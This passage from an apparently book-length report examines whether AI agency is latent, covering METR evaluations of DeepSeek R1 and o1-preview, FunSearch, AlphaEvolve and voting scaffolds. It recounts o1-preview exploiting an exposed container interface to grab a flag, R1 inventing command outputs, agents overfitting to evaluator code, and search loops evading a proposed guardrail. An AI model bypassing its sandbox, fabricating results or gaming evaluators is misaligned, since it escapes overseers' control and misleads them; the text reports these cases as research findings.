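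V3 did need a good scaffold, however. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports that the basic scaffold that had worked for most leading models was not enough. V3 tended to behave like a chatbot, and sometimes repeated the same failing action a very large number of times. Triframe improved its performance significantly, which fits the invented two-by-two table, where an elaborate scaffold helps most when the model has had no agent training. METR gives no score for V3 in the basic scaffold, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

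### How R1 failed

R1 sometimes wrote a command in its chain of thought and then made up the result, although the command had not run. It also occasionally gave no command or several when METR had asked for exactly one per turn. R1 recovered poorly when its code or plan went wrong, and could fail to fix its own program even after many attempts. METR thought R1 might have done better by starting again.

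R1's training may partly explain the invented results. During training, it could check a program only by reasoning through it and predicting what it would print. An agent has to stop and wait for the real output instead. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and V3, which had a different kind of post-training, also made up results occasionally.

The poor recovery is more surprising, since R1-Zero had learned to question its own reasoning so often. But a model can usually find a flawed step in a proof by rereading the proof. When a program fails on an unfamiliar computer, the cause may be a missing file or a wrong setting, and the model has to run something else to find out. R1 had practised correcting its reasoning on tens of thousands of problems but had hardly any practice at diagnosing failures this way.

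METR speculated that basic agent training could significantly improve R1. It made the same guess about V3, although elsewhere in that report it speculated that more elicitation, including training for agency, would not change the results much. The guess about R1 is reasonable, but it is only weak evidence. A better scaffold might also have helped, because R1's score on the development tasks rose noticeably during METR's few days of tuning.

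### The contrary case of o1-preview

OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. METR received it on September 3 and stopped testing on September 9, according to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). In a basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and did worse than public models without reasoning training. It was better than those models at making plans, suggesting corrections and writing code in one go.

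METR then changed the scaffold to use those strengths, for instance by having the agent choose among several options at each step. The resulting agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks, did in METR's standard scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. METR judged that only a small share of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of o1-preview.

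This looks much more like latent agency than R1's result does. A few days of work on the scaffold, with no change to the model, took o1-preview from below average to level with the best. But in the adapted scaffold, o1-preview advised other models, so some of the ability to act may have come from a partner model that could already act as an agent. The scaffold clearly brought out good judgment about what to do next, which is a large part of agency but not all of it.

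OpenAI's own tests contain a more direct example. In a hacking competition, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training was trying to break into a program that was meant to run in a container, an isolated environment for software. The container had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had accidentally left open the interface that controlled the containers. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, then started a new copy with a command that printed the secret text it had to find. OpenAI considered this harmless and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. Still, the model kept pursuing its goal after the intended method failed, and found another that nobody had planned. This single run doesn't show how often this happens, and o1-preview solved few of the hardest challenges.

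How strongly this supports latent agency depends on how OpenAI trained o1-preview, which it has not described in much detail. According to the system card, the o1 models learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught them to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. The card does not mention tools in its account of training. If OpenAI trained o1-preview only on problems with a final answer, as DeepSeek mostly trained R1, then the scaffold revealed an ability that came from reasoning practice and ordinary text. If the training also included running code or using a browser, the scaffold may merely have let o1-preview use skills it had practised. Its trouble with tools in the basic scaffold suggests that any such practice was limited.

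### Measuring the gap again

In June 2025 METR published new estimates for these models, using 131 tasks from its two main collections and a set of much shorter ones. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty:

| Model | Kind | 50% time horizon, minutes | 80% time horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 9 (4–18) | 1.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 22 (11–40) | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
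| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 update | Chat | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | Reasoning | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 |

V3's time horizon had fallen from 33 minutes to 18 even though the model was the same, so time horizons from different METR reports aren't directly comparable. R1's time horizon was now 46% longer than V3's, up from about 6% in March. This difference could be real even though the ranges overlap a great deal, because both models attempted the same tasks, and an unlucky selection of tasks would tend to lower both scores together. R1 could also use four times as many tokens per run, though METR didn't expect a higher limit to help V3 substantially.

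The March finding that reasoning added almost nothing therefore looks too strong. Reasoning seems to have helped, but much less than it did for mathematics. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the advantage nearly disappears, and the March update of V3 has the longest time horizon of the four DeepSeek models. Reasoning may have helped R1 with some longer tasks without making it much more reliable, but the 80% figures are too uncertain to establish this.

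OpenAI's pair shows a larger gain, with o1-preview's time horizon 2.4 times that of GPT-4o. But GPT-4o ran in METR's basic scaffold and o1-preview in one called Duet. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also notes that METR modified its usual scaffold for o1-preview, so the comparison mixes the effects of model and scaffold. The scaffold is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because METR's adaptations for o1-preview had produced smaller gains in other models. The two models may also differ in other ways, since OpenAI's account of o1's training doesn't identify the base model. V3 and R1 are a cleaner comparison because they are known to share a base and METR used almost the same scaffold for both.

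### What the updates changed

DeepSeek's later versions improved, but METR's numbers don't isolate the effect of agent training. The March 2025 update of V3 gained about 5 minutes and the May update of R1 about 4. DeepSeek had said it planned to add practice with tools and software engineering, but gains of this size could as easily come from better reasoning, better instruction-following or chance. The update to V3, the chat model, closed more than half of the original gap between V3 and R1, so it helped agent performance about as much as a good part of R1's reasoning training did.

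A larger jump came with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In METR's data, o3 has a time horizon of 92 minutes, compared with 39 for o1 and 31 for the May version of R1. OpenAI describes o3 as using tools within its chain of thought, for example to search the web or run Python. R1 lacked almost exactly this ability, which reduces a model's need to make up results while reasoning.

Practice with tools probably contributed to the jump. But o3 is also a newer model with stronger reasoning, and METR ran it in a different version of its scaffold from the one it used for R1. No figures are available for o3 before it learned to use tools, so the comparison is suggestive but can't separate the effect of practice from these other differences.

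### How little training is enough

If R1 lacked agent training, the amount it would have needed matters. *DeepSeek-R1* used hundreds of thousands of examples to teach a style of reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability should take much less training. One way to measure the amount needed is to restrict how much of the model the training can change.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) does this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters of a model, then comparing the result with the original model and with a fully trained one. If the original solves 20% of a set of problems and the fully trained model solves 80%, a partly trained model that solves 50% has recovered half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%, in models with many millions or billions of parameters.

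This is impressive because 100 parameters hold only 200 bytes if each takes up 16 bits, which is about as much as two sentences of plain text. Nobody could fit a course in algebra or network repair into that space, so the training must mostly have redirected the model toward things it could already do. Ten thousand parameters hold 20,000 bytes, or about ten pages, which could contain some real instruction. The researchers found that the recovered share follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grows. They suggest this relationship might help to distinguish elicitation from teaching, but a smooth curve has no obvious point at which one becomes the other.

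Several of R1's failures look like habits that a very small change might fix. The instruction "Write one command, then stop and wait for the result" fits easily into 200 bytes. METR put much the same instruction in R1's prompt and R1 still occasionally broke it, so a small amount of training might succeed where the scaffold's instructions only partly worked. Recovering from mistakes is less likely to be a habit, because the model has to work out what went wrong each time. The half of the gap that 100 parameters fail to recover may also contain most of the difficult cases, which are the ones that stop an agent from finishing a long task.

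*LIMI* (2025), short for "less is more", tested the idea on agents directly by training a model on a few dozen carefully chosen examples. The resulting model succeeded on 74.6% of the tasks in AgencyBench, a set of agent tasks, compared with 47.4% for the strongest competitor, the open-weight model GLM-4.5. In simulated customer service, LIMI beat another open-weight model, Kimi K2, by 45.6% to 28.9% on the shop version, but Kimi K2 led by 38% to 34% on the airline version.

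A gain of 27 points from a few dozen examples is large, but the choice of starting model weakens it as evidence of latent agency. LIMI seems to have started from GLM-4.5 itself, which already completed almost half of a set of agent tasks and so had presumably had considerable agent training. The examples may have refined a skill that GLM-4.5's developer had deliberately trained. The result would bear on R1 only if the same few dozen examples also worked on a model that had never practised with tools.

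Using only a few examples also limits what a model can learn much less than training only a few parameters does. A single record of an agent at work, including every command, error and correction, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Training on a few dozen of these records can adjust a model's parameters in far more detail than 200 bytes allows. The model could learn something new from them, such as how to test a repair before submitting it, much as a person can learn a procedure by watching it several times.

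Both results are better described as "quickly learned", since each experiment changed the model. As with GPT-4, a customer who cannot retrain the model has to rely on the scaffold. R1 was run with Triframe and a rule to ignore every command after the first, and the agent still sometimes invented its results.

A cleaner experiment would apply the parameter test to R1's own agent scores. Researchers could train 100 of its parameters on records of successful agent runs, then 10,000, then all of them, and measure each version in both a plain loop and Triframe. If training 100 parameters gave R1 most of the benefit of full agent training, the training its developer left out would have added little more than a habit. If the score kept rising until most of the parameters were trained, agent training would be supplying skills that R1 had not learned from practice at mathematics and code.

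## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: search loops that make scientific discoveries

DeepSeek-R1 did badly when it had to work out why something had failed and choose what to try next. An evolution loop doesn't require this of the model, which only suggests changes to a program. Ordinary code tests each suggestion, keeps the good ones and selects what the model sees next. Such loops have produced new mathematics since 2023, at first with a model specialized mainly in writing code.

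### One round of evolution

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, an evolution loop from Google DeepMind. The user supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores answers, and a starting program, which can be trivial. In outline, the loop is:

```
store = [starting program and its score]
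repeat:
    examples = pick high-scoring programs from store
    new_program = model(examples)
    score = evaluator(new_program)
    if new_program is valid:
        add new_program and score to store
```

The prompt lists two earlier functions from lower to higher score, labeled version 0 and version 1, and ends with the header of an empty version 2. The model continues this as it would any other text. Because the functions improve from one version to the next, a plausible continuation is a better function.

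A small packing problem shows how one round works. Suppose boxes hold 10 units each, and items of size 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2 arrive one at a time. Each item must go into a box before the next arrives, and the aim is to use as few boxes as possible. Fixed code finds the boxes with enough room, calls a short function to rate them, and puts the item in the box with the highest rating. The model can change only the rating function. One of FunSearch's real experiments has this design and starts from a rule called best fit, which prefers the box with the least space left over:

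```
def rate(item, space):
    return -(space - item)
```

Say the model responds with this version (the items and the new rule are invented):

```
def rate(item, space):
    gap = space - item
    if gap == 1: return -5
    return -gap
```

The evaluator runs both rules on the same items:

| Item | Best fit | New rule |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Box A, leaves 4 | Box A, leaves 4 |
| 5 | Box B, leaves 5 | Box B, leaves 5 |
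| 3 | Box A, leaves 1 | Box B, leaves 2 |
| 4 | Box B, leaves 1 | Box A, leaves 0 |
| 2 | Box C, leaves 8 | Box B, leaves 0 |

Best fit puts the third item in box A and leaves a gap too small for anything that follows. The new rule rates that choice −5 and box B −2, so it picks B and fills two boxes instead of leaving three partly empty. Each rule's score is the negative of the number of boxes it uses, so the new rule gets −2 and best fit gets −3. The code stores the new rule and will probably include it in a later prompt. If the model had written a rule that crashed, the code would have discarded it without showing the model the error.

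A gap of 1 is useless only because this list has no item of size 1, so a real evaluator scores each rule on many lists. FunSearch developed its packing rules on lists of 5,000 items, and the researchers tested them on lists of 10,000, where they used 0.44% more boxes than the reference minimum. Best fit used 3.90% more.

Always building on the current best program could trap the search in a dead end. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. From time to time, it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the remaining islands.

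### A million samples and 512 points

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are built from lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line. With two digits, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. Mathematicians know the maximum size only for lists of up to six digits.

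With eight digits there are 6,561 lists. The model wrote a function that gave each list a priority, and fixed code went through the lists in that order, adding each one that did not complete a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any previously known. The model was Codey, a Google model with extra training on code, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not train it on their problems. Their results took on the order of a million samples, yet only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

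They also studied how fast the largest cap sets grow as the lists get longer. Earlier work had shown that each extra digit multiplies the size by at least 2.2180 in the long run, and a FunSearch program raised this to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the positions very symmetrically. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how they restricted the search to symmetric solutions and quickly found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in this bound in 20 years. *X-evolve* (2025), a later loop, used the same idea to reach 2.2203.

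The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports what happened when the researchers removed parts of the loop. They used a difficult target related to cap sets, a collection of 3,003 vectors, and ran each version five times:

| Version | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---:|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
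| One population instead of several islands | 0 of 5 |
| Same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| Model writes the whole ordering, without the fixed skeleton | 0 of 5 |

Average scores were worst without the skeleton or without evolution. When the researchers replaced the model with random edits to the code, no run came within 240 vectors of the target, even after more than 50 million programs. StarCoder, an open model much smaller than today's, also missed the target but improved on the previous cap set bound. A full experiment with two million programs would have cost an estimated $800 to $1,400.

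*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes FunSearch as a form of enumerative search because it generated possible answers and tested them, which is a fair description of the code. But random edits failed, which suggests that Codey was much better than chance at guessing which changes were worth testing, although nothing in its training seems to have dealt specifically with cap sets.

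### Thousands of samples instead of millions

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used the same basic loop with stronger models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced most of the suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function, up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
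| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
| Gain from a stronger model | None | Yes |

AlphaEvolve's main result was a new method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that AI models multiply constantly. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices needs 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49, and AlphaEvolve's needs 48 and works with complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in an arithmetic with two numbers or could not be applied to larger matrices by dividing them into blocks. AlphaEvolve found its method by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods.

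AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For Google's data centers, it wrote a rule of a few lines for assigning jobs to machines, a version of the packing problem in which each job needs both processing power and memory. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Another program it wrote made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used component of language models by 32% and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although Google's later design tools independently found the same simplification.

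Novikov and colleagues tested the loop by removing parts of it. On the matrix problem, performance fell when they left out earlier programs, background information or the larger model, or when they let the model change only one function. On a geometry problem, performance also fell when they sent the same starting program every time. These results suggest that the parts they tested help, but they come from the team that built the loop and cover only two types of problem.

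People still did important work before the loop began. Mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead it to valid solutions. If a score measures the wrong thing, the loop optimizes for the wrong goal and gives the model no opportunity to flag the mistake.

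### How much does evolution add?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an open evolution loop called ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The other shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

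Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sampling with random examples did so on six, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so the exact counts could easily change with more runs. The results still make it hard to credit the discoveries mainly to a clever selection rule.

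Changing the problem mattered more than the search did. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing of 26 circles in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three runs without them.

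These findings appear to contradict the experiments in which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed evolution. Differences between the models may explain much of this. Codey wrote short functions and needed many small improvements, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete optimization program in one reply. The problems and budgets also differed. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions (how many equal spheres can touch a central one), none of the methods with a $20 budget, including simple sampling and ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate loop, got past 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593.

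In a larger comparison, Gupta and colleagues (cited in *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 fixed search strategies the same budget and found that none was reliably better than a simple baseline. If repeated sampling performs nearly as well as an evolution loop, some discoveries need only a competent model, a well-chosen set of possible programs and an evaluator that can recognize success.

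### When the model checks its own proofs

Olympiad problems ask for proofs in ordinary language, which a short program cannot score. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the model itself as the checker. Their scaffold takes each problem through these steps:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
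3. Under a different prompt, the same model goes through the proof line by line and lists errors and gaps without fixing them.
4. Optionally, it reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution, and the scaffold returns to step 3.

The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them up on the first attempt, so each extra call also gave it more tokens to reason with.

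All three models solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in this loop. For comparison, the evaluation group MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one:

| Model | Best of 32, score | In the loop, problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

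Huang and Yang give the loop's score as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. The two columns also differ in how much computing the models used, because Huang and Yang ran the loop repeatedly until it produced a solution. They first gave Gemini hints on two problems, such as suggesting induction, and later solved both without hints by using more computing. MathArena made a cleaner comparison by testing Gemini both ways on a university competition. Gemini scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% in the loop, which would have moved it from 92nd place to 3rd among 434 human contestants.

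Huang and Yang conclude that the loop turns "latent capabilities" into proofs. That describes the model's competence reasonably well, since the model could already find and repair most of its mistakes. The result is weaker evidence of latent agency, because the scaffold decided when to check, revise and stop, and a few lines of code supplied much of the persistence that R1 lacked.

Without an outside evaluator, the loop can only be as reliable as the model's checking. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes another system that solved five of the same six problems. The system also produced solutions to open conjectures in number theory, but human experts later found that some were wrong. A false proof of an Olympiad problem is easy to catch because the answer is already known, while finding the error in a research proof can take an expert weeks.

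### Agents that direct their own search

By 2026, developers were replacing the single model call with a coding agent that could read files, run experiments and revise its work. *AgentGA* (2026) distinguishes loops that select a program or prompt from ones in which an agent chooses its actions and decides when to stop. *CORAL* (2026) takes the second approach with a team of agents, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues take it further in AgentDiscover:

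| Decision | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | CORAL and AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good answer | A person, through the evaluator | A person, through the evaluator |
| Which earlier attempts to look at | Code | Agent |
| What to try next | Code picks a program, model proposes a change | Agent |
| When to submit a program for scoring | Code, after each proposal | Agent |
| When the run ends | Code or a person | Mostly the budget, though an agent can end its own session |

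*AlgoEvo* (2026) lets the agent end the whole run.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that fixing the search strategy in advance wastes what a strong model knows about searching. They gave several systems the same model, Claude Opus 5, and up to $118 each to speed up a program for a simulated processor. AgentDiscover, which lets an agent direct the search, cut the running time to 960 cycles. The best loop run by code was EvoX, which can change its search strategy during a run and reached 1,098. CORAL's agents direct the search too, but they reached only 1,148, so letting an agent direct the search was not enough to beat the best code-run loop. AgentDiscover also keeps its past attempts in a database and regularly starts a new agent with an empty history, which seems to help it abandon ideas that have stopped working.

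Its comparison with code-run loops changes two things at once, because the agent both directs the search and does more work on each program. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, separated the two by using the same coding agent to write programs in both versions of their system. In one version, code chose which earlier program to build on, which notes to keep and when to change direction. In the other, the agent made these choices. On a task of filtering noise out of signals, the average score was 0.760 with code in charge and 0.639 with the agent in charge. The difference on circle packing was small. Runs directed by the agent used 19% to 28% more tokens.

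This result is based on three runs of each version, and the agent in charge had to reread a history that kept growing. AgentDiscover's database and fresh starts address this weakness, so the agent in charge may have lacked a good memory more than good judgment. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) also found mixed results. An evolution loop beat a coding agent on a factory scheduling problem when both used the same DeepSeek model, while coding agents did better at improving a mature program for planning routes.

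Agents have a clearer advantage in building the programs themselves. Ai and colleagues used their system to improve OR-Tools, a Google optimization package with about 680,000 lines of code, far too many for one prompt. The agent had to find the relevant functions, edit several files and keep them consistent. With code directing the search, it improved the solver's score by 13.2% on 300 test problems, compared with 4.6% when it worked alone for 50 rounds. Because the best result came from a trained agent inside a code-run search, it is hard to attribute the success to either the agent or the search.

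A search still needs a good evaluator when an agent runs it, and the need may be greater. Farahbakhsh and colleagues discovered that the usual evaluator for the signal task could give high scores to programs that did not solve it. AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the faulty evaluator and 0.795 after they corrected it. Three systems partly overfitted to the test when Ai and colleagues let them read the evaluator's code. Their scores rose by an average of 0.093 on the original test but only 0.009 on unfamiliar kinds of signal.

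### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that it can, since a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

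OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens each if all 10,000 ran throughout. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

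The work cost far more than an evolution loop. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million.

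The agents decided much more for themselves than the model does in FunSearch, but people directed the project. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls them "autonomous AI agents under their direction". OpenAI's staff assigned some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. This resembles selection in an evolution loop, but with promising ideas instead of scored programs.

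According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge had been using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The dispute is mainly about credit, but if the agents had started with the key idea, their success would be weaker evidence of what they could work out for themselves.

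The proof shows that agents can make progress without a score for every attempt. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it cannot rate an unfinished idea the way FunSearch's evaluator rates a packing rule. The agents had to judge which partial results were worth pursuing, with some help from the staff. This required more ability to pursue a goal than Codey needed in FunSearch. But it is poor evidence that the ability was latent, because a leading model built in 2026 had probably received a great deal of agent training.

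### Is the whole loop an agent?

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model only answers one prompt at a time. The evaluator defines the goal, the store of programs is the memory, and a budget or a person ends the run. Codey, the model in FunSearch, never had to notice that it was stuck or return to an abandoned idea. It could contribute to new mathematics just by writing short functions well, so a discovery does not by itself show that the model can pursue a goal.

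The system as a whole still seems autonomous if agency is defined to cover the model and the scaffold together. Nobody approves each program before AlphaEvolve runs it, and the loop keeps working toward its goal until its budget runs out. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a coding agent. However, the system's choices are narrow. It can write and test programs, but it cannot decide to reformulate the problem, as the mathematicians did with cap sets.

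The claim about latent agency fails despite this reply. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with random edits, the loop remained just as autonomous. It had the same goal and memory, and it continued through more than 50 million programs without anyone's approval, but it was much worse at finding good ones. If random edits can replace the model without making the system less autonomous, the autonomy must come from the code.

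The reply is more troubling for a developer who wants to offer reasoning without autonomy, because customers with a suitable evaluator can automate the work without an agent-trained model, as with Agentless. Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 per problem, and Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to businesses. Open-weight models can work too. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the small model gpt-oss-20B beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem after some extra rounds.

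These search loops need an evaluator, which limits their use because few everyday jobs have a score that software can calculate quickly and reliably. But this limit offers little protection where success is easy to check, as in a hacking challenge that ends when the program prints a secret text. The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal would check each answer before releasing it. It may be less effective against these loops, because a small change to a function can look harmless on its own, and the purpose of the search may appear only in an evaluator that the model never sees.

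## A puzzle of a million steps: what splitting a task can and cannot do

An evolution loop can work despite thousands of bad suggestions because its evaluator throws them away. In many long tasks, though, each step builds on the last, so one mistake can ruin everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

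The same arithmetic means that a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the task length at which the chance of success falls to *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate on each step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. A scaffold can improve accuracy in this way without changing the model, by splitting the task into steps and checking each one.

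### Moving twenty disks

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks it takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. Leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution themselves had been reliable only up to five or six disks, or 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. It made every move correctly inside a scaffold that did the following for each one:

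1. Send the model a fresh prompt with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. Ask for the next move and the resulting position in a fixed format.
3. Discard any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the format.
4. Count the remaining replies as votes, and ask for more until one answer leads every other by three.
5. Put the winning position into the next prompt.

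Splitting the task makes voting practical. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and two replies would hardly ever agree.

Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies also helped. Long replies often came from a model that had made an early mistake and then kept going over the same reasoning. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In preliminary tests, the researchers had repaired badly formatted replies. Rejecting them instead reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, the kind of error that voting is worst at correcting.

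### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that only two answers are possible, the right one with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*, and that voting stops when one leads by *k*. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins this mirror image, which has probability *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. The same ratio therefore holds for all winning sequences together, and the chance that the right answer wins is

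1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

For *p* = 0.99 and 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

| Required lead, *k* | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no real vote) | 10,486 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 107 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, adding one vote to the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer. The average number of votes per move is roughly *k*/(2*p* − 1), where *k* is the required lead and *p* is the chance that a vote is correct. That gives 3.1 votes for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four, so a third more calls raises the chance of a perfect solution from 34% to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The error rate of gpt-4.1-mini was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

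Assuming a single wrong answer is pessimistic, because wrong votes may be split among several answers. It is more optimistic to assume that every vote on every move is independent and has the same chance of being right. If one position misleads the model 60% of the time, more voting makes the result worse. A single reply is right 40% of the time, a vote with a lead of three 23%, and a vote with a lead of four 16%.

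The million-move run came close to such a position at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. In some replies, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. Two versions of this mistake recorded the resulting position differently, so the scaffold counted them as separate answers, which may have helped the correct answer win.

A much shorter puzzle can defeat the method. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a similar scaffold on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a single row have to change places. With 13 of each color, the solution takes only 195 moves. Most moves were easy for OpenAI's o4-mini, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. With isolated steps and voting, it solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 of each color, 16% with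 12 and none with 13. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighboring positions. This solved the puzzle with 13 of each color in 76% of runs. Completely isolating each step had kept old mistakes out of the prompt but also removed the context the model needed to notice new ones.

### What people supplied

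Every prompt in the Tower of Hanoi experiment contained a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. These two rules determine every move, so a short program could solve the puzzle without a model. Meyerson and colleagues knew this, and included the strategy to test whether a model could carry out a plan, not whether it could invent one.

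People also decided what counted as a step, what each prompt should contain and how many steps to run. The model never chose a subgoal or decided when to stop. The experiment is therefore almost the reverse of what the latent agency argument needs. The first step of that argument is that the scaffold contains little skill at the task, but here the scaffold contained the whole method, and a loop provided the persistence over a million moves.

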